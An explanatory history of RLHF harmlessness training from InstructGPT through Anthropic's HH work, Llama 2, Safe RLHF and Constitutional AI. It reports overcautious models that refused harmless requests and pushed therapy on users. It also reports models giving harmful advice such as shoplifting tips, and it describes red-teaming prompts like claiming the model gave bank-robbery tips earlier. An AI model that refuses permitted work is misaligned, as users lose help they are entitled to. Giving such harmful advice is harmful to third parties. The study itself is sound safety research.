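The InstructGPT models usually followed users' instructions, even when the result could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues considered this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. In one example, the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder, and answered none of them. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice, including bribing or threatening an employee.

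OpenAI instructed annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked responses. A reward model fitted to such rankings gives a useful answer a high score whatever its purpose, and PPO then makes that answer more likely. OpenAI acknowledged that following instructions more closely could make the models easier to misuse. To prevent this, the models would have to refuse some requests, and OpenAI described getting them to do so reliably as an open research problem.

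## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, April 2022

A month after OpenAI described InstructGPT, Anthropic published its own version of the method. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, so they collected separate sets of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters, less than a third the size of the largest InstructGPT model.

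### Two tasks in one chat window

Annotators talked with the model in a chat window. After each message they wrote, the window showed two responses, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from two different models. The annotator picked one and marked how strong the preference was, and the conversation continued from that response. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Bai and colleagues threw out those with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight.

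In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with anything that can be done in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as plan a bank robbery or use abusive language, and picked the more harmful response. The researchers reversed the red-teaming choices for training, so the reward model learned to give the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected.

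In red-teaming conversations, annotators picked the worse response, which kept the conversation moving towards harm and let them find out how far they could push the model. As a result, the data contained few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request, and Bai and colleagues thought this had increased the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers sent their regular annotators ideas for both tasks. One suggestion for red teaming was to pretend that the model had given useful bank robbery tips the day before, and to ask for more. Another was to ask why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, a question that a good assistant should challenge.

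### What annotators understood by "helpful"

Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what counted as helpful or harmful, because they were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what the two words should mean. They also hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

Annotators got some guidance on helpfulness, mostly about honesty and getting to the point. One page of instructions used the example of a cat owner who has just got a dog. A good response suggests introducing the animals slowly and giving each a safe place to retreat to. Bad responses include a link to a made-up website, an invented statistic, and advice credited to the assistant's son. Annotators also read on that page that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so helpfulness was not the only criterion in the helpfulness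 comparisons.

The guidance had limited effect. Annotators often preferred responses containing broken web links, although clicking a link is one of the easiest ways to check a fact. The researchers had not expected annotators to check much.

Most of the annotators were based in the United States and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers evaluated only these 20, by reading their conversations, and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They expected that someone who writes well and has interesting conversations would also judge responses well. They later added people from Upwork, which brought the regular group to around 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did mainly red teaming.

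Selecting annotators by their writing was quick but did not directly test their judgement. Their choices turned out to match the researchers' only about 63% of the time, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the published data, found quality problems.

### Three batches of comparisons

The comparisons came in three batches, each using better responses than the one before.

| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
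|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

At the start of the project, the only model available was the context-distilled one, which behaved much as if it had been given a long prompt of polite, accurate conversations. Almost all the harmlessness data comes from this model. In its notes to the public release, Anthropic says the harmlessness comparisons come only from this model.

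The second batch used rejection sampling. The language model writes k responses to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the annotator sees only the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues mostly used k = 16, with a reward model trained on the first batch. The best of 16 random responses would fall, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the reward model's ranking of all the language model's possible responses to that message. The language model does not change, so all of the improvement comes from selection.

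Rejection sampling is slow because the model has to write every response in full before the annotator can see one. Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a fixed sum per task, pointed out that these conversations took longer, and the researchers raised their pay.

Annotators liked the responses from rejection sampling better as k, the number of responses generated per message, increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The final RLHF models did about as well as rejection sampling with k = 64, or better, though this comparison is rough because the settings differed. Reinforcement learning can therefore train into the model an improvement that would otherwise require generating 64 responses to every message.

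### Departures from OpenAI's recipe

Anthropic left out the first stage of InstructGPT's training, in which Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of responses written by annotators. Bai and colleagues instead started reinforcement learning from the context-distilled model. The only human demonstrations behind that model were the 14 conversations that two researchers had written for the prompt. Bai and colleagues considered their procedure somewhat simpler than OpenAI's, with only three essential steps: collecting comparisons, training a reward model and reinforcement learning.

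Anthropic's largest reward model was also much bigger than OpenAI's, which had 6 billion parameters. Anthropic trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, so it could train its largest policy with a reward model of the same size.

#### Practice on public data

Anthropic trained the reward models on pairs from public websites before training them on the annotators' choices, as it had in earlier work. This first stage is called preference-model pretraining. The pairs included Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism.

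Askell and colleagues had found that it was better not to use these pairs directly as rankings. If text A was better than text B, they made two new pairs. In one, A labelled "good" had to score higher than A labelled "bad", and in the other, B labelled "bad" had to score higher than B labelled "good". Because the text within each pair is identical, the model learns whether the label fits the text without having to rank A against B. After fine-tuning on 500 human comparisons, reward models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on the rankings. With 5,000 comparisons, the advantage was about 2 points. This is probably because Reddit popularity differs from what annotators want, so a model pretrained on the rankings must first unlearn them.

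Pretraining of this kind helps reward models learn more from the same human comparisons, but it does not replace them. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their helpfulness reward models and found that doubling the number of comparisons improved accuracy about twice as much as doubling the number of parameters, though both gains were small.

#### A KL penalty that hardly matters

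In reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used the same kind of KL penalty as OpenAI but set its coefficient to 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's 0.02. The KL divergence between the policy and its starting model usually stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose a response with a 0.1-point lead only 52.5% of the time. With OpenAI's coefficient, a divergence of 100 would give a penalty of 2 points, and people choose a response with a 2-point lead 88% of the time.

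A divergence of 100 is also a large change. Over a response of 128 tokens, the maximum Anthropic allowed, it would mean that the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, about 2.2 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The penalty therefore did little to keep the policy close to the starting model, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

OpenAI had poor results with no penalty. The size of the reward model may explain some of the difference, since a weak penalty also caused fewer problems with the larger reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Developers still have to find a suitable coefficient by trial. *RLBFF* (2025) tried 0.01 and 0.05 when training its policy and got better results with 0.01, which is ten times Anthropic's value, although its reward had a different scale.

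#### Prompts written by a model

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. Anthropic had no such customers, so it took 137,000 prompts from the first two batches of comparisons and generated another 369,000 with a large language model. The researchers showed this model about ten good messages from annotators and had it write more. Policies learned about equally fast from either kind of prompt, and the researchers mixed them for variety. A prompt could contain a whole conversation, but the policy wrote only the next response, so its training didn't account for how that response affected later turns.

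### Retraining every week

As the policy improves, it starts to write responses better than any in the reward model's training data. The first batch of comparisons is mostly useful for training the reward model to distinguish poor responses from mediocre ones, and provides little information about the difference between good and very good ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores and suspected that this gap in the data was the cause.

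To address this, they collected new comparisons of responses from their best policy, added them to the old ones, and trained a new reward model on all the data and a new policy against it, both from scratch. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and called it "iterated online RLHF". The method resembles the 2017 experiments, where the reward model kept learning as the policy played. Ouyang and colleagues had also described repeating their last two stages, but took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

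Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more alike, and comparing two similar responses yields little information. To keep some variety, the researchers used several policies in the chat window at once, taken from different weeks and different points in training. They also let the Upwork annotators edit a response, and treated the edited version as preferred to the original. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons from the weekly rounds came from these edits.

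The final reward model's accuracy suggests that the responses had become harder to tell apart. On comparisons held back from training, it predicted the annotator's choice 74% of the time for responses from the first model, 70% for those from rejection sampling, and 67% for those from the weekly RLHF models. Telling good responses apart may take more skill, and the reward model had fewer good responses to learn from. Two good responses are also likely to be closer in quality, so accuracy would likely fall even if the reward model had learned all it could.

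Annotators clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to RLHF models trained only on the first two batches. The newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained one reward model and policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch, and another pair on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. All other settings were identical. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

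The test shows that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number between poorer ones. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the weekly rounds, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. Bai and colleagues also pointed out that their annotators had probably improved during the project. The later comparisons may have been better partly for that reason.

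### The effect of harmlessness training

Bai and colleagues trained helpful-only models on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and HH models on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Annotators found the helpful-only models much easier to lead into harmful behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper that built on these models, also describes the HH model as significantly more harmless. However, the HH models did worse than the helpful-only ones when judged only on helpfulness.

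Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) examined harmlessness more closely, using 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack successfully. Plain language models, models with a prompt asking for good behaviour, and models using rejection sampling showed no such trend.

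### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, and it mixed in pretraining text to limit the damage. Anthropic did not do this, but its larger models got worse on only one test, a collection of trivia questions called TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, science, common sense and story completion. Without solved examples in the prompt, the HH models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher on average than the plain language models of the same size. With examples, the averages were about the same.

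Models smaller than roughly 10 billion parameters did worse on a wide range of tests after this training, so anyone who had studied only small models would have concluded that it always damages a model's abilities. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models forget less when they learn something new. They also raised the possibility that the comparison data suited large models better than small ones, because nearly all of the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models.

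Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since the InstructGPT model whose scores fell had 175 billion parameters. The choice of tests probably matters. InstructGPT's largest losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, and Anthropic tested neither. Both companies used HellaSwag, but most of InstructGPT's loss on that test had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, a stage that Anthropic skipped. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Anthropic's do not establish that RLHF leaves every ability intact. Two years later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* still described lower scores in reasoning and mathematics as a known side effect of training on preferences that depended partly on the strength of the KL penalty.

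#### Programming and summaries

Annotators had rarely discussed code, so programming was a good test of whether the training would interfere with an unrelated skill. The researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training in conversation. They then tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes a function from its description and software runs the code to see if it works. RLHF again lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

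The researchers gave the largest model, with and without RLHF, up to 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked. The RLHF model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, even though reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs and so might be expected to reduce the benefit of further attempts.

The gains from RLHF were modest, though. The original code model improved more when the researchers gave it a prompt with a description of a helpful assistant and a few sample conversations, including a couple about code. When the prompt contained faulty code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they had started from, although a truly helpful assistant would presumably try to write correct code anyway.

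The researchers trained reward models on a mixture of their own conversation comparisons and the summary comparisons that OpenAI had published in 2020. The large models were as accurate on each kind of data as reward models trained on that kind alone.

#### Truthfulness and bias

The larger models also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. Bai and colleagues set a demanding standard, arguing that a model that really follows instructions should do as well without solved examples as a model without RLHF does with them. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between performance without examples and performance with them, which was one of the better results.

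The results on bias were mixed. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in the test, but that does not mean they treated the groups more equally. Their associations between occupations and gender were very close to those of the original language models. The researchers worried that the training might have made their models well behaved only on the surface.

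### Comparison with hired writers

To compare the assistant with people rather than with another model, Bai and colleagues hired successful, well-reviewed writers on Upwork, showed them some examples, and asked them to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last response from each conversation and had their models write a replacement. To avoid presenting a lucky result, they generated 17 responses from each model and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle.

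Annotators preferred the HH model's response to the writer's 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's 51% of the time, so both models were roughly level with the writers. This order is odd because annotators had preferred the helpful-only model when judging helpfulness in their own conversations. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the writers' prompts, which differed from the messages annotators usually sent.

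The researchers warned against overinterpreting the result. They called many of the writers' prompts "softball questions", broad and easy to answer well. One writer asked for everything the assistant knew about fracking, and the model's balanced paragraph was arguably better than the writer's, which relied on a doubtful statistic. The conversations also did not seem to offer much practical value. The researchers had spent tens or hundreds of hours with the models and were confident that they could find many questions that a person would answer better. When one of them asked whether five is greater than seven, the model said it was. When challenged, it gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number.

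The annotators would also have had trouble noticing some of the mistakes. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model gave a fluent answer with a few errors that most readers could not have spotted without a reference book. In another response, it corrected a short text properly but then partly misdescribed its corrections. A reward model trained on the choices of people who miss such errors would not learn to penalise them. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback does not discourage mistakes that are too subtle for annotators to see, and they advised against relying on this feedback to make models honest.

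## The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic's HH models resisted harmful requests better than its helpful-only models did, but annotators found them less helpful. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the most helpful answer to a question like how to rob a bank is also the most harmful. But early versions of the assistant were also unhelpful with ordinary, harmless requests. Bai and colleagues looked for the causes in both the reward model and the policy.

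### Reward models that choose the wrong response

Researchers trained reward models on eleven mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not affect the result. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other.

Each comparison has two responses, so choosing at random would score 50%. A reward model that scored 50% on harmlessness would have learned nothing about harm from the helpfulness data. A model that scored 10% would have learned to prefer the more harmful response, and reversing its choices would make it 90% accurate. Scores far below 50% therefore mean that the two sets of comparisons train reward models to have opposite preferences. A reward model trained on helpfulness gives the higher score to the fuller,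 more cooperative response, which in a red-teaming conversation is usually the more harmful one. A model trained on harmlessness gives the higher score to the more guarded response, which people asking for help usually reject.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured this conflict in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons and tested them on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and safe ones that only sound dangerous. The table shows how often the models scored the right response higher.

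| Training comparisons | Requests the assistant should refuse | Requests it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The models trained only on harmlessness had learned little more than to prefer a refusal, whatever the request. A model that always preferred a refusal would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Training on both kinds of data gave much better results overall, but in each column the mixed models did worse than the specialised ones.

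The conflict was milder in large models. In Anthropic's experiment, the larger reward models did well on both kinds of comparison over a wide range of mixtures, while the smaller ones were more sensitive to the balance. Bai and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and giving harmlessness more weight in the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness comparisons, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the model with 52 billion. Average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1, probably because there were about twice as many helpfulness comparisons and the extra weight roughly evened out their influence.

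Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data first identifies the type of request and then scores the response accordingly. Larger models may be better at identifying the type. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from those of typical helpfulness prompts. In the largest model, a random red-teaming prompt was further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the researchers had used no red-teaming examples to set up the measure. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%. Smaller models separated the prompts less well.

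Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because whether the assistant should refuse depends on the request, and requests that call for opposite responses may use many of the same words. Mixing two kinds of comparison does not always create a conflict, since large reward models learned to score both summaries and conversations without losing accuracy on either.

### The origin of evasive responses

Early in the project, many of Anthropic's RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

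To see what had gone wrong, Bai and colleagues tracked the policy's reward separately on helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts. Its average score on red-teaming prompts climbed to the upper end of the range in the harmlessness comparisons, where the reward model had few training examples. Its average on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the usual range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

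Refusing is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on any red-teaming prompt. Helpfulness improves more slowly because a good answer to an ordinary question takes knowledge, judgement and clear writing. Advice to see a therapist works much like a refusal, since it is a safe reply to almost any unhappy message.

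Anthropic's harmlessness data made this worse because red-teaming annotators always continued from the more harmful response, so comparisons after the first turn taught the reward model what to avoid but not what a good reply looks like. More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because if the least harmful response is a flat refusal, the policy can learn it quickly and then has little room to improve.

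Bai and colleagues wanted a better model, a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to persuade the person to drop it. It might tell a would-be bank robber about the danger to the staff and ask what had led to the plan. Teaching this would require annotators to pick the best response instead of the worst. But in early trials, some annotators were confused by having to provoke harmful behaviour and also choose the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. The researchers decided that any future attempt would need clearer instructions.

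In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which gave the policy more practice on messages where a refusal scores badly. This only partly solved the problem. When someone asked the final HH model who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it began with a similar disclaimer but then explained US law and said yes. It answered other sensitive questions directly, such as whether people with mental illness are crazy. The researchers could adjust the balance between the two aims to produce models that avoided nearly all sensitive topics or models that almost always engaged with them.

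### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes chat assistants with up to 70 billion parameters that the technology company Meta trained and released for others to use. Like Anthropic, Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then picked the safest response, whereas Anthropic's had picked the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good response should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and, where possible, offer further information, which is close to Anthropic's idea of a hostage negotiator.

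Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last 249,356, as more annotators joined and the existing ones worked faster. The total was 1,418,091, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had used.

The researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They reasoned that separate models would make the task easier, because a single model would have to tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response. About 10% of the safety model's training data was still helpfulness data, which made it noticeably better at choosing between two safe responses. Half of the helpfulness model's data came from safety comparisons and public datasets.

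This mixing probably explains why neither model scored below chance on the other's comparisons. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the helpfulness model, at 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

The safety model could also classify a single response as safe or unsafe. Annotators had labeled the safety of each response in a pair, and Meta left out pairs where they preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the pairs that remained, both responses were safe in 47%, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta added a term to the model's loss that trained it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 73% to 90%.

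#### The rule for combining the scores

In the PPO stage, the policy needs a single reward for each response. Meta did not average the two scores but used a rule to choose between them:

- If Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe responses, the reward is the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is also the safety score.
- In all other cases, the reward is the helpfulness score.

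Two of Meta's examples show how much the tag can change the reward. One response explained in detail how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme, and scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.21 if the prompt were tagged but 0.98 if it were not, because a safety score of 0.21 is above the threshold. The other response refused to help a car dealer cheat customers, and scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. The tag would raise its reward from 0.20 to 0.95.

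The threshold catches some dangerous responses to untagged prompts, but not all. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but it would also penalize more safe responses.

Before training, the researchers converted the 0-to-1 scores back to an unlimited scale by taking the logarithm of the odds, so 0.98 became 3.9 and 0.21 became −1.3. They then rescaled the results to keep them in proportion to the KL penalty.

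#### What more safety data did

To measure how safety training affected helpfulness, Meta trained six versions of the model, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and with anywhere from zero to about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the safety scores rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers thought helpfulness held steady because they already had plenty of helpfulness data.

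However, the average did not show some clear failures. Meta wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet. As Meta added safety data, the share of these prompts that the model wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27%. On Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts, wrong refusals rose from one case to eight, or about 0.05% of the total. Most users would probably never see a wrong refusal, but people who asked about sensitive subjects, or used a word like "bomb" innocently, might see them often.

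In one ordinary prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination", and invited her out for a slice. When trained without safety data, the model accepted happily and complained about pineapple. When trained with all the safety data, it turned down the invitation and objected to the word "abomination". The helpfulness score fell from 0.84 to 0.04, while the safety score rose only from 0.58 to 0.70.

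Meta found another source of evasiveness when it used context distillation to train the model to behave as if it had been told to be safe and responsible. The method caused more wrong refusals on ordinary prompts, and even on hostile prompts it could replace a good answer with vague, generic warnings. Meta therefore used it only on hostile prompts, and only where the safety model scored the new answer above the old one.

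### Safe RLHF and a limit on harm

Bai and colleagues had observed that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. *Safe RLHF*, from researchers at Peking University, built its training objective on the same idea, training the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a set limit.

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they did not have to decide which mattered more. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

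An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A second model, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give more harmful responses a higher score. The zero point of an ordinary reward model is arbitrary, but a limit on harm needs a fixed one. The researchers therefore imagined a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and gave it a cost of zero. In training, every response labelled unsafe counts as more harmful than this imaginary one, and every response labelled safe counts as less harmful. For a single response with cost C, this adds

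loss = −log σ(s × C)

where s is 1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds a loss of only 0.13, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Positive costs thus come to mean harmful and negative costs harmless.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less, but the researchers could not enforce this with reinforcement learning. Instead they limited the average cost, to at most 0 in the first round of training and at most −3 in the next two. The policy then trains to maximise

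(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

During training, the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 80% of the total weight by λ = 4. As λ falls, training shifts back toward helpfulness, so the policy is less likely to keep raising its harmlessness score after it is safe enough, as Anthropic's early policies did.

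The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, adding new red-teaming prompts from the second round on. Annotators marked 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original.

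Alpaca-7B was weak enough on both helpfulness and harmlessness to improve on both at once, so these gains do not show that the two aims no longer conflict. In a more informative test, the researchers compared Safe RLHF with seven policies trained on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one aim at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better in GPT-4's evaluation.

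Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but gained far less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF policy. The annotators had trouble separating the two criteria at first, and the researchers wrote two guides with examples to explain the distinction.

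The limit on average cost can still allow a very harmful response. If nine responses each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a version that ensures this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes balancing reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing its parameters.

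### Goals or data

Bai and colleagues blamed the conflict partly on their data but believed that some of it was real. The later results support both views. A detailed answer to the question about serial killers is harmful however carefully a company collects its comparisons. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict for such requests, and a developer has to decide which comes first. Responding to a request for a sweet recipe or a complaint about a bad day helps the user and harms nobody, so an evasive reply to either is a training failure.

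Meta's results suggest that better comparisons reduce such failures but do not eliminate them. Its annotators picked the safest response, and average helpfulness held steady as safety data increased, but the model wrongly refused borderline prompts more often. Meta also had far more data than Anthropic and used two reward models, so the annotators' choices may not be the only reason average helpfulness held steady. None of these projects tested this directly by changing only whether annotators picked the best or the worst response.

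Part of the difficulty may be that helpfulness and harmlessness rely on some of the same neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that were most active in their helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. About half were the same in both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, activity from one specialised model usually raised accuracy while activity from the other lowered it, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tests.

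Small models may therefore have to use the same neurons to learn two incompatible aims. This would fit Anthropic's finding that the conflict shrinks as reward models grow. But because these models trained on Anthropic's comparisons, the experiment cannot show how much of the conflict comes from limited capacity and how much from flaws in that data. Bai and colleagues expected caution to reduce helpfulness somewhat even in models that were trained better. Anthropic's next method, Constitutional AI, aimed to reduce evasiveness by training models to explain their objections. A 2026 study examined the order in which models should learn the two aims.

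## Why harmlessness training starts from a purely helpful model, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's annotators prioritized helpfulness when they ranked responses to train InstructGPT. In the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues said were what they really cared about. A clear answer to a question about shoplifting could therefore rank high in training but count against the model in the final evaluations.

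The researchers accepted this mismatch because teaching the model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The main difficulty was that harm depends on how people use a response. Abusive text is harmful when it comes from a customer-service chatbot, but a developer may need thousands of examples of it to train a filter. Annotators saw only the prompt, so they could not know how people would use the response. Early in the project, annotators marked whether each response was potentially harmful, but this took too much guesswork. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

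When InstructGPT's annotators judged what a user wanted, they also considered truthfulness and possible harm, so the model was not strictly helpful-only. They put helpfulness first when the aims conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues planned to work on refusals next and suggested, among other things, maximising the reward while limiting harmful behaviour, as *Safe RLHF* later did. Anthropic used a model that put helpfulness first to produce the training data for a harmless one.

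### Criticism and revision

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, describes a way to train a harmless assistant without any human judgements of harm. Its constitution is a short list of principles in plain English. The researchers chose the word partly to stress that every developer of an assistant has to choose some principles, even if they stay hidden. Human comparisons also contain principles implicitly, but nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what those principles are. A written list is easier to inspect, and developers can change it without collecting new annotations.

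The researchers began by giving a helpful-only model 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had generated the rest. The model answered each prompt, usually in a harmful way. The researchers then instructed it to identify what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi network. The model first recommended an app, then criticised its answer because hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and finally advised against doing it.

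For every prompt, the model critiqued and revised its response four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. Some principles dealt with harm in general and others with particular kinds. The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

They also tried the question about stealing from a grocery store that InstructGPT had answered with practical advice. The helpful-only model also gave tips, but its first revision said stealing was unethical and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. Later rounds changed little. The second critique described the response as perfect, and the fourth said the mention of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggested a child had asked it.

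The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The researchers still kept the critiques because they may partly show how the model arrived at its revision.

The researchers scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, but the researchers expected it to make the responses more varied, which helps in reinforcement learning because a policy can only learn from responses it tries.

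### Which model Anthropic trained

Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained language model, which had not been through RLHF, on the revised responses, rather than continuing to train the helpful-only model. The abstract of *Constitutional AI* is easy to misread on this point because it says that an "initial model" writes and criticises the responses, and then describes finetuning "the original model" on the results. The fuller account of the method in the paper specifies a pretrained model.

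The helpful-only model therefore influenced the new assistant through the text it wrote, and its own parameters did not change. Revisions alone would have taught the pretrained model little beyond how to handle harmful requests. To keep the new assistant useful, the researchers also had the helpful-only model write two responses to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts from annotators. They then trained the pretrained model for one pass over the combined set of about 731,000 revisions and 271,000 helpful responses.

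This supervised stage can shorten the reinforcement learning that follows, because a model that already tends to explain its objections does not have to learn to do so by trial and error.

### Harmlessness comparisons from a language model

In Constitutional AI, a language model replaced human annotators in judging harmlessness, so the researchers first tested how well models could recognise harm. They used 438 pairs of responses, each with a known better answer. About half were new and deliberately hard, and some of these paired an evasive response with a harmless and more helpful one. Large models did much better when they reasoned step by step before choosing, and came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match those reward models.

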